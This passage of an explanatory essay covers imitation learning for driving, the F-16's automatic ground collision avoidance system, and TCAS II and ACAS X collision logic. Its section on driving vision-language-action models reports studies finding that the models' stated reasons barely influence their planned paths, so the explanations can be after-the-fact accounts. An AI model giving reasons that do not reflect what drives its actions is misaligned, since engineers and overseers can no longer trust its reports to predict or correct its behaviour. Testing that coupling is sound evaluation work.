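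More recordings of the expert may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls because the laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. The researchers found the same problem in a *Super Mario Bros.* game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program trained to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle because its training data contained no example of getting free.

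Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the computer trains a copy. The copy then drives, and the expert supplies the action he would have taken in each situation it reaches. The computer adds these answers to its data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 data points. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and it did not fall at all after 15.

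DAgger changes the arithmetic in two ways. The error rate e now refers to the situations the copy itself reaches. The cost of each mistake also depends on how well the expert could recover from it. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ e × u × T

In the steering example, if each mistake adds at most five wrong steps, or one second of error, the expected total over a minute is at most 1.5 wrong steps. The total now grows in proportion to the length of the drive. But when even the expert could not recover, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. This is the case for a car that brakes too late or a helicopter that starts its flare too low.

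DAgger is also much easier to use in a game than on a road, because it requires letting an imperfect copy of the expert steer and get into trouble. Meanwhile, the expert has to say how he would steer. If he normally corrects his steering by feeling the car respond, his answers may differ from what he would do at the wheel, because the car is responding to the copy's steering instead of his.

### Whether the drift is inevitable

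The T² result depends partly on how mistakes are scored in training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copies trained with a logarithmic score, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They proved that the loss then grows only in proportion to T, even if the expert is not consulted again. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the same policy is used at every step, and that the set of candidate policies includes the expert's own. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy did not fall further behind the expert on longer runs.

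Steering adds a further difficulty because an angle can take any value, so a copy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, as it could match a chess move. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that guarantees of the kind Foster and colleagues rely on cannot be obtained in such cases. For some systems, the copy's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the expert is consistent and the system tends to damp out disturbances. The result covers copies whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and have at most a fixed amount of random noise. It concerns specially constructed worst cases, so it does not conflict with the walking robot's good performance, but it does mean that good results on one machine don't guarantee good results on another.

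If the system is unstable, as a bicycle is with its handlebars held still, recordings of the expert may not be enough, whatever learning method is used. Simchowitz and colleagues found that sufficiently varied recordings can solve the problem. If the recordings show the expert recovering from many small errors, the copy has examples to follow when it makes similar ones.

Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before taking in new information. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this together with more varied demonstrations. Chunking reduces the build-up of errors, and it improved a policy's performance in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. However, it would delay the response to an emergency that began partway through a chunk. At ten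 actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, so if a child stepped out at the start, the car would not respond until the chunk ended.

### Why emergencies are hardest to copy

Emergencies are rare in recorded data. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) note in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that models trained on large datasets of human driving handle a wide range of traffic, but that these datasets often contain too little collision avoidance for a model to learn it from data alone.

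Suppose a driver has to brake hard for two seconds to avoid a crash once in 100 hours. At ten records a second, the emergency takes up 20 of 3.6 million records. A system trained to copy the driver could get all 20 wrong and everything else right, and its error rate would be one in 180,000, which is almost perfect by the usual measure. Better drivers' recordings are the best guide to ordinary driving, but they contain even fewer examples of emergencies because these drivers slow down early and avoid them.

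In the few emergencies on record, people may also have swerved in different directions, and a program that minimises the squared error in steering would learn the average of left and right. Sammut and colleagues avoided a similar problem by training on one pilot at a time. Many recent systems use diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into one plausible path. These models can represent several distinct responses, so they can produce a swerve to the left or right instead of the average, provided they are trained on examples of both.

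Engineers can give each emergency more weight in training or add simulated ones, but then somebody has to decide the right response. The helicopter researchers could ask the pilot to perform autorotations on purpose, but nobody can stage emergencies with real children in the road to record how drivers respond.

### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent driving policies, which researchers call vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce both a planned path and a written reason for it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is meant for rare, dangerous situations, where its developers say policies trained only by imitation remain brittle. They built a dataset that pairs driving decisions with short explanations of their causes, such as stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing. The model first learns to imitate these examples, then trains by reinforcement learning,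 in which it receives higher scores for better reasons and for actions that agree with them.

A reason may carry over to scenes that look quite different. For example, "someone may come out from behind that vehicle" applies to both a child behind an ice-cream van and a cyclist behind a lorry. A system could therefore learn more from a small number of recorded emergencies, provided the reason really influences its driving.

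Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They kept the camera images the same, changed the reasons each model had written and let it produce a new path. One kind of edit replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear and the car should keep its speed. Since any change of wording might alter the output a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked out the camera images.

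Changing the meaning of the reason moved the planned path only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues also tested three of the models by using image-editing software to remove the object a model had given as its reason, then running the model again to see whether its text and path changed. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded any that still showed traces of the object, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. Across the study, they found that the reasons were only weakly connected to the driving. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had been trained only by imitation, but Alpamayo-1.5 had also had reinforcement learning, which had not removed the problem.

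The models may still drive well. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, a car that ignores the text is safer. But an engineer who reads that the car slowed for a pedestrian cannot assume that it would have kept its speed on an empty crossing, or that it will slow for the next pedestrian.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can tell which parts of a scene matter. When a car approaches a green light, for example, the light affects it now, a pedestrian beside the crossing would affect it only after stepping into the road, and a vehicle parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such differences, based on real driving scenes, and gave them to ten driving models and three general-purpose ones.

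The best model answered 70.6% correctly and four did worse than random guessing, although five questions in six had only two possible answers. Driving models also scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built from, so training on driving had reduced their ability to answer questions about it. The researchers then described a hypothetical change to the scene, such as the light having been red, and compared each model's new path with a reference path. Most models either overreacted or kept roughly to their original path. Models that answered the questions better did not plan better paths.

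That comparison involves few models, and its reference paths are computer-generated because nobody can record what a driver would have done if the light had been different. An AI model also drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers had to correct them in 46% of the scenes. The editing experiment by Manalu and colleagues is more direct evidence of whether a model's actions depend on its reasons, since it changes only the reason.

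Long verbal reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, as the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out. The survey warns that a model's text may explain an action after the fact without having determined it. People do much the same when they explain their own fast reactions, but engineers can test a driving model's explanation. If it gives a child in the road as the reason for braking, they can rerun the scene without the child and see whether the car still brakes.

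## Pulling up before the ground: the F-16's automatic recovery system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, which accident investigators call controlled flight into terrain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) identifies it as the leading cause of death among US Air Force fighter pilots and attributes a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years to it.

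Every fighter pilot learns to recover from a dive by rolling the wings level and pulling up hard. In the accidents the automatic system is meant to prevent, the pilot does this too late or not at all. The system can use the same manoeuvre, so its designers mainly had to decide when it should take over, since the pilot may be unconscious or may be flying low on purpose.

### Why warnings failed

Amy Burns, who managed the development of the automatic system at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the Air Force had put six different warning systems on the F-16 before it automated the recovery. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes several of them. One sounded when the aircraft sank below an altitude the pilot had chosen, and another when it sank below a chosen height above the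 ground. A third covered the first three minutes after take-off. A more elaborate one estimated how much height the aircraft would lose in a pull-up, allowing for the pilot's reaction time, and called "Pull up!"

A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and move the stick. But a pilot on a low-level run is already watching the ground, so a warning that early seems like a false alarm to him. Engineers call an alarm or automatic intervention a "nuisance activation" if there was no danger or the human would have coped. After enough of these, pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off. A later warning would have annoyed them less but left a distracted pilot too little time to react.

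However well timed, a warning can't help a pilot who has blacked out because a hard turn drained the blood from his head. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that put the resulting incapacity at 28 seconds, during which a jet descending at 125 m/s would lose 3.5 km of altitude. A disoriented pilot may hear the warning but respond in a way that makes things worse. If he is upside down without realising it, pulling back on the stick takes him towards the ground.

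Burns said that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite all six systems. Suplisson reports, more cautiously, that the rate for US military fighters showed no statistically significant change in 40 years, so the warnings may still have prevented a few crashes. Extra training did not solve the problem either, and Griffin and colleagues add that flying experience did not predict which pilots would crash.

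### Three requirements in order

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Shapiro explains them in *Point of Recovery*. The system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation. While meeting both conditions, it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

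When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority and the system stays inactive. For example, if the system cannot confirm that its own data are sound, it does not take over, even if the aircraft is about to crash. The designers accepted some preventable crashes because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they wanted a system that pilots would leave on. Suplisson argues that the system can succeed at the third requirement only if it meets the first two.

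### How the system picks the moment

An early version from the 1980s measured the distance to the ground directly below with a radar altimeter, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Since 1992 the system has used a stored terrain map and the aircraft's GPS position. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. At low speeds, where the wings cannot produce that much, the system allows for a gentler pull of as little as 2 g.
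2. It selects the part of the map that the aircraft could reach. In straight flight this is a fan spreading out ahead. In a turn the fan extends towards the inside of the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction.
3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. The result is a side view of the terrain, like a skyline, which a computer can check quickly.
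4. It lays the predicted recovery over this profile and adds a safety margin. If the two touch anywhere, it requests a recovery.
5. The flight-control computer checks that the other components are working properly, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

The system tests whether the recovery path would clear the ground, so a pilot can dive straight at a mountain without triggering it as long as a pull-up started at that instant would still clear the summit. Two arrowheads on his head-up display move together as the limit approaches. He can also add to the automatic recovery by pulling harder. The first pilot the system saved was conscious and pulled 7 g, which took him clear of the ground sooner than the automatic 5 g would have.

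Keeping only the highest point in each strip caused nuisance activations when test pilots flew low along a canyon. The scan picked up the canyon walls and treated them as if they lay straight ahead, so the pilots could not fly as low as they wanted. According to Suplisson, the engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the scan. This reduced the nuisance activations but also reduced the protection.

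### Measuring when a pilot would pull up

To avoid interfering, the system has to act later than an alert pilot would. The Air Force measured how late that was in flight at Edwards Air Force Base in California between January and October 1997. Pilots asked to describe their own timing might have been wrong, as people who catch balls well are when they confidently explain how they do it.

Test pilots flew F-16s at the ground at various dive and bank angles and triggered a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. An autopilot function then flew each recovery in the same way so that the runs were comparable. After each run, the pilot rated his anxiety. If he had been comfortable, he repeated the run and triggered the recovery at a lower height. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the ratings also showed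 when a pilot had accidentally triggered a recovery earlier or later than he intended.

Earlier researchers had looked for a minimum height. The 1997 team instead measured the time available, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground with the standard recovery. The boundary between an acceptable recovery and a nuisance was about 1.5 seconds. This time is counted back from the last moment at which the recovery would still work, which is before impact, although Air Force Magazine describes it as 1.5 seconds "from impact".

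Burns said her team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, give 1.5 seconds as the trigger. The two figures are consistent in Suplisson's account, where 1.5 seconds is a boundary the aircraft must cross before the system may act.

The pilots only had to act on their own limit and then say how anxious they had felt, which is much easier than stating the limit as a rule in seconds. The result is an observer's description of a tacit threshold, based on a small group of test pilots who knew they were diving at the ground and were paying attention to it. Lyons and colleagues note that pilots leave themselves more room in turbulence or poor visibility. This should not cause nuisance activations, because those pilots would pull up before the system did.

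### How much height is left

Suppose an F-16 is diving at a steady 250 m/s (about 490 knots) with its wings level over flat ground, and the 5 g pull begins at once. At a dive angle γ, gravity takes up cos γ of the 5 g, so the flight path bends upwards at a rate of g(5 − cos γ)/V, where V is the speed. The aircraft is meanwhile descending at V × sin γ. Adding up the descent until the aircraft is level gives

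height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(5 − cos γ) / 4]

The time available, multiplied by the rate of descent, gives the extra height above this minimum:

| Dive angle | Rate of descent | Height a 5 g pull-up uses | Height at the pilots' limit (1.5 s available) | Height at which the system acts (0.8 to 0.25 s available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 43 m/s | 24 m | 89 m | 59 to 35 m |
| 30° | 125 m/s | 210 m | 400 m | 310 to 240 m |
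| 60° | 217 m/s | 750 m | 1,080 m | 920 to 800 m |

In the 30-degree dive, a test pilot would pull up by the time the aircraft is about 400 m above the ground, which is 3.2 seconds from impact. If he does not, the system takes over between 310 and 240 m and clears the ground by 30 to 100 m. A pilot who waited until 1.5 seconds from impact would be at 188 m and could not recover with a 5 g pull. If the aircraft starts on its side or upside down, it loses roughly another 125 m for each second spent rolling upright.

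No single altitude would suit all three dives. A floor of 800 m would be barely high enough at 60 degrees, and at 10 degrees it would interrupt a pilot who had more than 17 seconds to spare. The F-22 programme still adopted the automatic pull-up, but with a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan.

### Flight tests and saves

Shapiro reports that the system had flown 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure by the time testing ended in 2010. If those recoveries were a fair sample, a true failure rate above about one in 560 would be unlikely, but the testers chose the conditions. Griffin and colleagues say the system would have prevented every past F-16 ground collision that happened with the landing gear up, so their claim doesn't cover aircraft about to land.

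Shapiro also describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, could only watch from another jet and radio him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft rolled upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the pilot had woken in time. After the flight, the head-up display recording showed that the student had been unconscious and that Auto GCAS had taken over.

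The F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a figure of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and that judgement is most reliable when the pilot was unconscious. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is about to fit it to two more aircraft types, as reported in Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

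Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who gave the absence of false alarms as their main reason for trusting the system. Other reasons included the arrowheads and the system's use of the manoeuvre they had learned in training. All 15 had worked with the system, so they may have been better disposed towards it than other pilots. Lyons and colleagues also warn against too much trust, because a pilot who expects the system to save him may fly more aggressively and could use the arrowheads to judge how low he can go.

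### Limits of the map and the manoeuvre

The F-16's map comes from a radar survey that the space shuttle *Endeavour* made in February 2000, with a height recorded about every 90 m. It is far more consistent than earlier maps, which in places were wrong by hundreds of feet. The radar often recorded the tops of forests and buildings instead of the bare ground, which is useful because the aircraft must avoid those too. But the survey reached only as far north as 60 degrees, about the latitude of Oslo, and left gaps that the mapping agency had to fill. The map also doesn't show structures built after the survey, such as new masts.

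Auto GCAS also depends on the aircraft's other computers. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V without the system disappeared off the island's east coast with its pilot. The air force said a computer failure could have been responsible, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A former F-16 instructor said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

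Pulling up works well for a fighter because it can climb over most things in front of it. A loaded transport aircraft might have to begin climbing miles before a mountain that it could easily fly around. A system that could only pull up would either take over far too early or fail to clear the summit. Suplisson therefore used a computer to find the best escape path for simulated heavy aircraft, with turns allowed. That path needed less forceful control, or could start later, than one chosen from five fixed manoeuvres.

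Such a search was still too slow to run in flight. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested a simpler method on a Learjet, using digital terrain instead of real mountains. The computer keeps predicting three or five fixed escape paths and does nothing as long as one is clear. When all of them are about to hit the terrain, it flies the one with the longest time before a collision. Trombetta concluded that three paths were enough, provided each included a climb. But nobody had measured how late the pilots of heavy aircraft would pull up, so the 1.5-second limit may not apply to them.

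In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version that NASA had built for light aircraft. It prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. When they ran it on the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily on more than 30% of them. Many of these activations were near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground to land, and errors in the recorded altitudes caused some of them. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found few nuisance activations in test flights with NASA's software, but they had only 61 hours of flying. The recorded tracks cover far more ordinary flying. Designers of automatic brakes for cars face the same trade-off between false alarms and late action.

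### Avoiding nuisances without predicting the path

Altunkaya and Özkol propose replacing the predicted recovery with a control barrier function. This is a quantity that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Here it can be h, the aircraft's height above the terrain minus a safety buffer. Waiting until h reaches zero would be too late, because a diving jet cannot stop descending at once. The rule therefore takes account of how fast h is changing as well. A simple version is

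h″ + 2p × h′ + p² × h ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate of change of height (negative in a descent), h″ is the vertical acceleration, and p is a number that sets how early the rule takes effect. The controller passes on the pilot's commands while the inequality holds. When a command would break it, the controller changes the command just enough to keep it true. If this begins early enough and the aircraft can pull as hard as the rule demands, h never falls below zero.

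p is hard to choose. In a steady dive h″ is zero, so the rule takes effect when h equals twice the rate of descent divided by p. Suppose p is 0.75 per second and there is no buffer. In the 30-degree dive, the controller intervenes at 333 m, later than a pilot would have pulled up but still in time. In the 10-degree dive, it intervenes at 116 m, although a pilot would have waited until 89 m. In the 60-degree dive, it intervenes at 577 m, which is too low for a 5 g pull-up to succeed.

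Altunkaya and Özkol therefore make the rule adapt to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, using settings optimised in advance. They count a recovery as nuisance-free if the aircraft comes exactly as close to the ground as the buffer allows, with at least one control at its limit until that point. Further barrier functions keep the recovery from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Their controller recovered a simulated F-16 from 849 of 850 dives without a nuisance activation. It would take flight tests like those of 1997 to establish whether pilots would agree that the recoveries were free of nuisance.

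### When the obstacle is another aircraft

Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and many happen in mock dogfights. Pulling up is a poor way to avoid another aircraft, which may be above or may pull up too. The air-to-air version, Auto ACAS, selects from nine manoeuvres. Seven combine a roll with a pull, one pushes the nose down, and one holds the present course and locks out the pilot's controls until the danger has passed. The aircraft exchange data by radio, and their computers jointly select a combination of manoeuvres that keeps the aircraft apart. As in Auto GCAS, the recovery begins at the last possible moment so that it does not disrupt the exercise.

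The two systems can also conflict, since dodging another aircraft may send a jet towards the ground, and pulling up may send it into another aircraft. AFRL combined them in an integrated system, Auto ICAS, which has to check each escape manoeuvre for both dangers. It successfully completed a flight-test programme in 2017. But the radio link used in the tests was unsuitable for everyday service, and AFRL reported a few years later that the only remaining technical obstacle was the lack of a fast, encrypted replacement.

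Even with a suitable link, two aircraft can coordinate their manoeuvres only if both carry the equipment. The collisions listed by Air Force Magazine include one between an F-16 on a training flight and a civilian Cessna, which killed both people in the Cessna. Airliners need protection from aircraft of many kinds, and their collision-avoidance system normally gives the pilots instructions instead of taking the controls.

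## Avoiding other aircraft: from hand-written rules to a computed table

Large airliners worldwide carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Congress made it compulsory in US airspace after a light aircraft and an airliner collided over Cerritos, California, in August 1986, according to AIN (2026). TCAS II first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

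TCAS II measures the distance to another aircraft accurately but its direction rather poorly, so sailors' constant-bearing rule would suit the system badly. The system's procedure relies mainly on time and height.

### How TCAS II chooses an instruction

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, describe the procedure, which the computer repeats throughout the flight:

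1. It divides the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) by the speed at which the gap is closing. An intruder 5 nautical miles away and closing at 900 knots will arrive in 20 seconds.
2. If this time is below a threshold, it extends both flight paths as straight lines to check whether the aircraft will also be too close in height.
3. If they will, it predicts the result of a climb and of a descent. It strongly favours the direction that does not take the aircraft through the intruder's altitude.
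4. It looks for the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves enough room, such as "do not climb".
5. It updates the prediction as the encounter develops, and may reverse the instruction or strengthen it from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute.

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down.

Straight-line prediction fails in some ordinary situations, so engineers wrote extra rules for them. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots have three minutes left by the calculation in step 1, but a turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore also calculates a shorter time that allows for the intruder accelerating towards the TCAS aircraft. Other rules suppress alerts about aircraft that will pass well to one side, or delay an alert if waiting might avoid sending one aircraft through the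 other's altitude. If a climb and a descent would give equal separation, TCAS II selects the descent.

The specification takes 744 pages of diagrams to define all this, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the justification for some of the rules has been lost. The rules also depend on one another. When engineers tried to correct how TCAS II estimates the period of greatest danger, the correction had unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. Michael Castle, an engineer advising the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a safety conference that only a few people really understood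 the code, according to Rosenkrans's *ACAS X* (2014).

### What pilots do with an instruction

TCAS II has to assume how the pilot will respond to an instruction in order to predict its result. The international standard assumes that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. If the instruction changes, the standard assumes a delay of 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.35 g.

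Suppose that 25 seconds before an intruder passes, a pilot in level flight receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who matches the standard will have gained about 460 feet by the time the intruder passes, compared with about 335 feet for one who takes 10 seconds to respond.

Many pilots do not meet the standard. According to The Air Current, the FAA has said that 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, and that far fewer comply near the ground. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an industry article that argues for better traffic displays, cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. The article says this may happen because startled crews look outside or at a display to confirm the danger, or wait for the controller, whose instructions they normally follow.

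In 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 initially followed a controller instead of TCAS and missed another of the airline's jets by a few metres. The two aircraft carried 677 people. The next year, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen, Germany, after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

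### Replacing rules with costs

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, using methods developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave and assign a penalty to each undesirable event. A computer then works out the advice with the lowest expected penalty, so engineers no longer write down what to do in each situation.

The model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each possible next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, give the details of an early version:

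- The states record the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, the current advisory and whether the pilot is following it.
- The actions are to stay silent, to advise a climb or a descent, and to strengthen, weaken, reverse or end an advisory.
- The transition probabilities describe what may happen in the next second. The intruder's vertical speed changes at random. A pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of starting to do so each second, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds.
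- The cost function charges 1 for a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It charges 0.01 for a first alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for strengthening an advisory. A tiny reward for each second of silence encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger is over.

These figures make one near-collision as bad as 100 alerts.

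The computer finds the best action for every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. At that moment the cost of each state is simply 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise. For each earlier second,

J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J<sub>k−1</sub>(s′, a′)

Here J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left and choosing the best actions after that. C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state, and "min" means the lowest expected cost among the possible next actions a′.

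A small example shows how this determines when to alert. Two aircraft at the same height will pass each other in three steps. In each step without an alert, the intruder has a 50% chance of climbing or descending out of the way. Once an alert is active, the chance that the aircraft separate in a step rises to 90%. Aircraft that have separated stay separated. An alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and a near-collision carries a penalty of 1.

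| Steps left | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Alert |
| 2 | 0.01 + 0.1² = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 | Alert |
| 3 | 0.01 + 0.1³ = 0.011 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | Wait |

The penalty for waiting always uses the best result from the row above, because a pair of aircraft that is still level will face that decision next. With three steps left, waiting has a slightly lower penalty than alerting, because the conflict will resolve itself half the time and an alert one step later still works well.

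Nobody has to write a rule for the timing, but it depends heavily on the cost of an alert:

| Cost of an alert | When the system alerts | Chance of an alert | Chance of a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | At once | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | With two steps left | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | With one step left | 25% | 2.5% |

ACAS X delays its advice for the same reason. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt an early version from its published design. When both aircraft were flying level at the same height, the rebuilt version waited a long time before giving any advice, because the aircraft were unlikely to stay at the same height.

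### Using the table in flight

The computer does all this work before the aircraft takes off and stores the expected costs in lookup tables. In the early version, a single table covering every combination of about 472,000 vertical states and 730,000 horizontal ones would have had to cover some 340 billion combinations. Because the advisories affect only vertical movement, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer could solve the two parts separately. The vertical part took two and a half minutes on an ordinary processor. In flight, the system estimates how long it will be until the aircraft are close horizontally and uses that estimate to combine the tables.

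A collision avoidance system also has to allow for imperfect measurements. TCAS II works from a single best estimate of the intruder's position and motion, while ACAS X uses a set of weighted samples, each representing one possibility. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the intruder is flying level and a 20% chance that it is descending towards the aircraft. If issuing no advisory has an expected penalty of 0.002 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, the weighted average is 0.0176. If issuing an advisory has an expected penalty of 0.013 in either case, ACAS X issues it because 0.013 is lower, even though the intruder is probably harmless.

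The system looks up these costs once a second, interpolating between entries where necessary. It uses the aircraft's vertical speed to estimate whether the pilot is following its advisories. It also adds some costs during the flight, such as those that prevent it from advising a descent when the aircraft is close to the ground.

In one simulated encounter, the expected penalty was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for giving no advice and 0.055 for advising a climb, so ACAS X advised a descent. It strengthened that advice two seconds later, and the aircraft ended up 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II advised the descent six seconds later than ACAS X, and the aircraft nearly collided.

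Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also examined what happens when pilots don't respond as a table assumes. They computed one table for a pilot who always responds after exactly the standard delay and others for pilots whose responses vary. When they tested the first table with simulated pilots who responded at random and often ignored changes of instruction, near-collisions were 142% more frequent than with pilots who responded after the standard delay. A table designed for those variable pilots was about as safe as the first one for pilots with the standard delay, but it raised the share of encounters with an alert from 11.5% to 12.9%, compared with 47.5% for TCAS II.

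### Turning pilots' expectations into costs

A table can have a low expected penalty and still give advice that pilots would find absurd. Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months on this problem and produced nine versions of the table. They simulated each version on encounters generated from US radar data and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They examined hundreds of cases by hand, then adjusted the penalties and recomputed the table.

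In the first version, reversals were nearly five times as common as with TCAS II. One encounter contained ten reversals in 21 seconds, so the crew would have heard contradictory orders, and the aircraft still came too close. Pilots had told the designers of TCAS years earlier that reversals were confusing, and the cost function already included a penalty for them. But the penalty was too low, and nothing limited the number of reversals. The team raised the penalty and made it infinite for a second reversal. By the last version, reversals were about two thirds less common than with TCAS II.

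Pilots are also reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below, even when crossing its altitude is safest. The first version advised these crossings 54% more often than TCAS II, and the last version 53% less often.

Early versions of the table issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS II but more orders to climb or descend, which are the most disruptive kind. The team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one, so the table gave milder advice, such as levelling off, more often. The final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS II. The paper gives the reduction in all alerts as 59% in one place and 50% in another.

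Many of the alerts that disappeared had been unnecessary. More than 80% of TCAS II alerts occur during normal operations, and about half of those recorded in the US involve aircraft correctly passing 500 feet above or below each other. When two aircraft approach head-on in level flight with that separation, TCAS II always alerts, but the final version of ACAS X does not.

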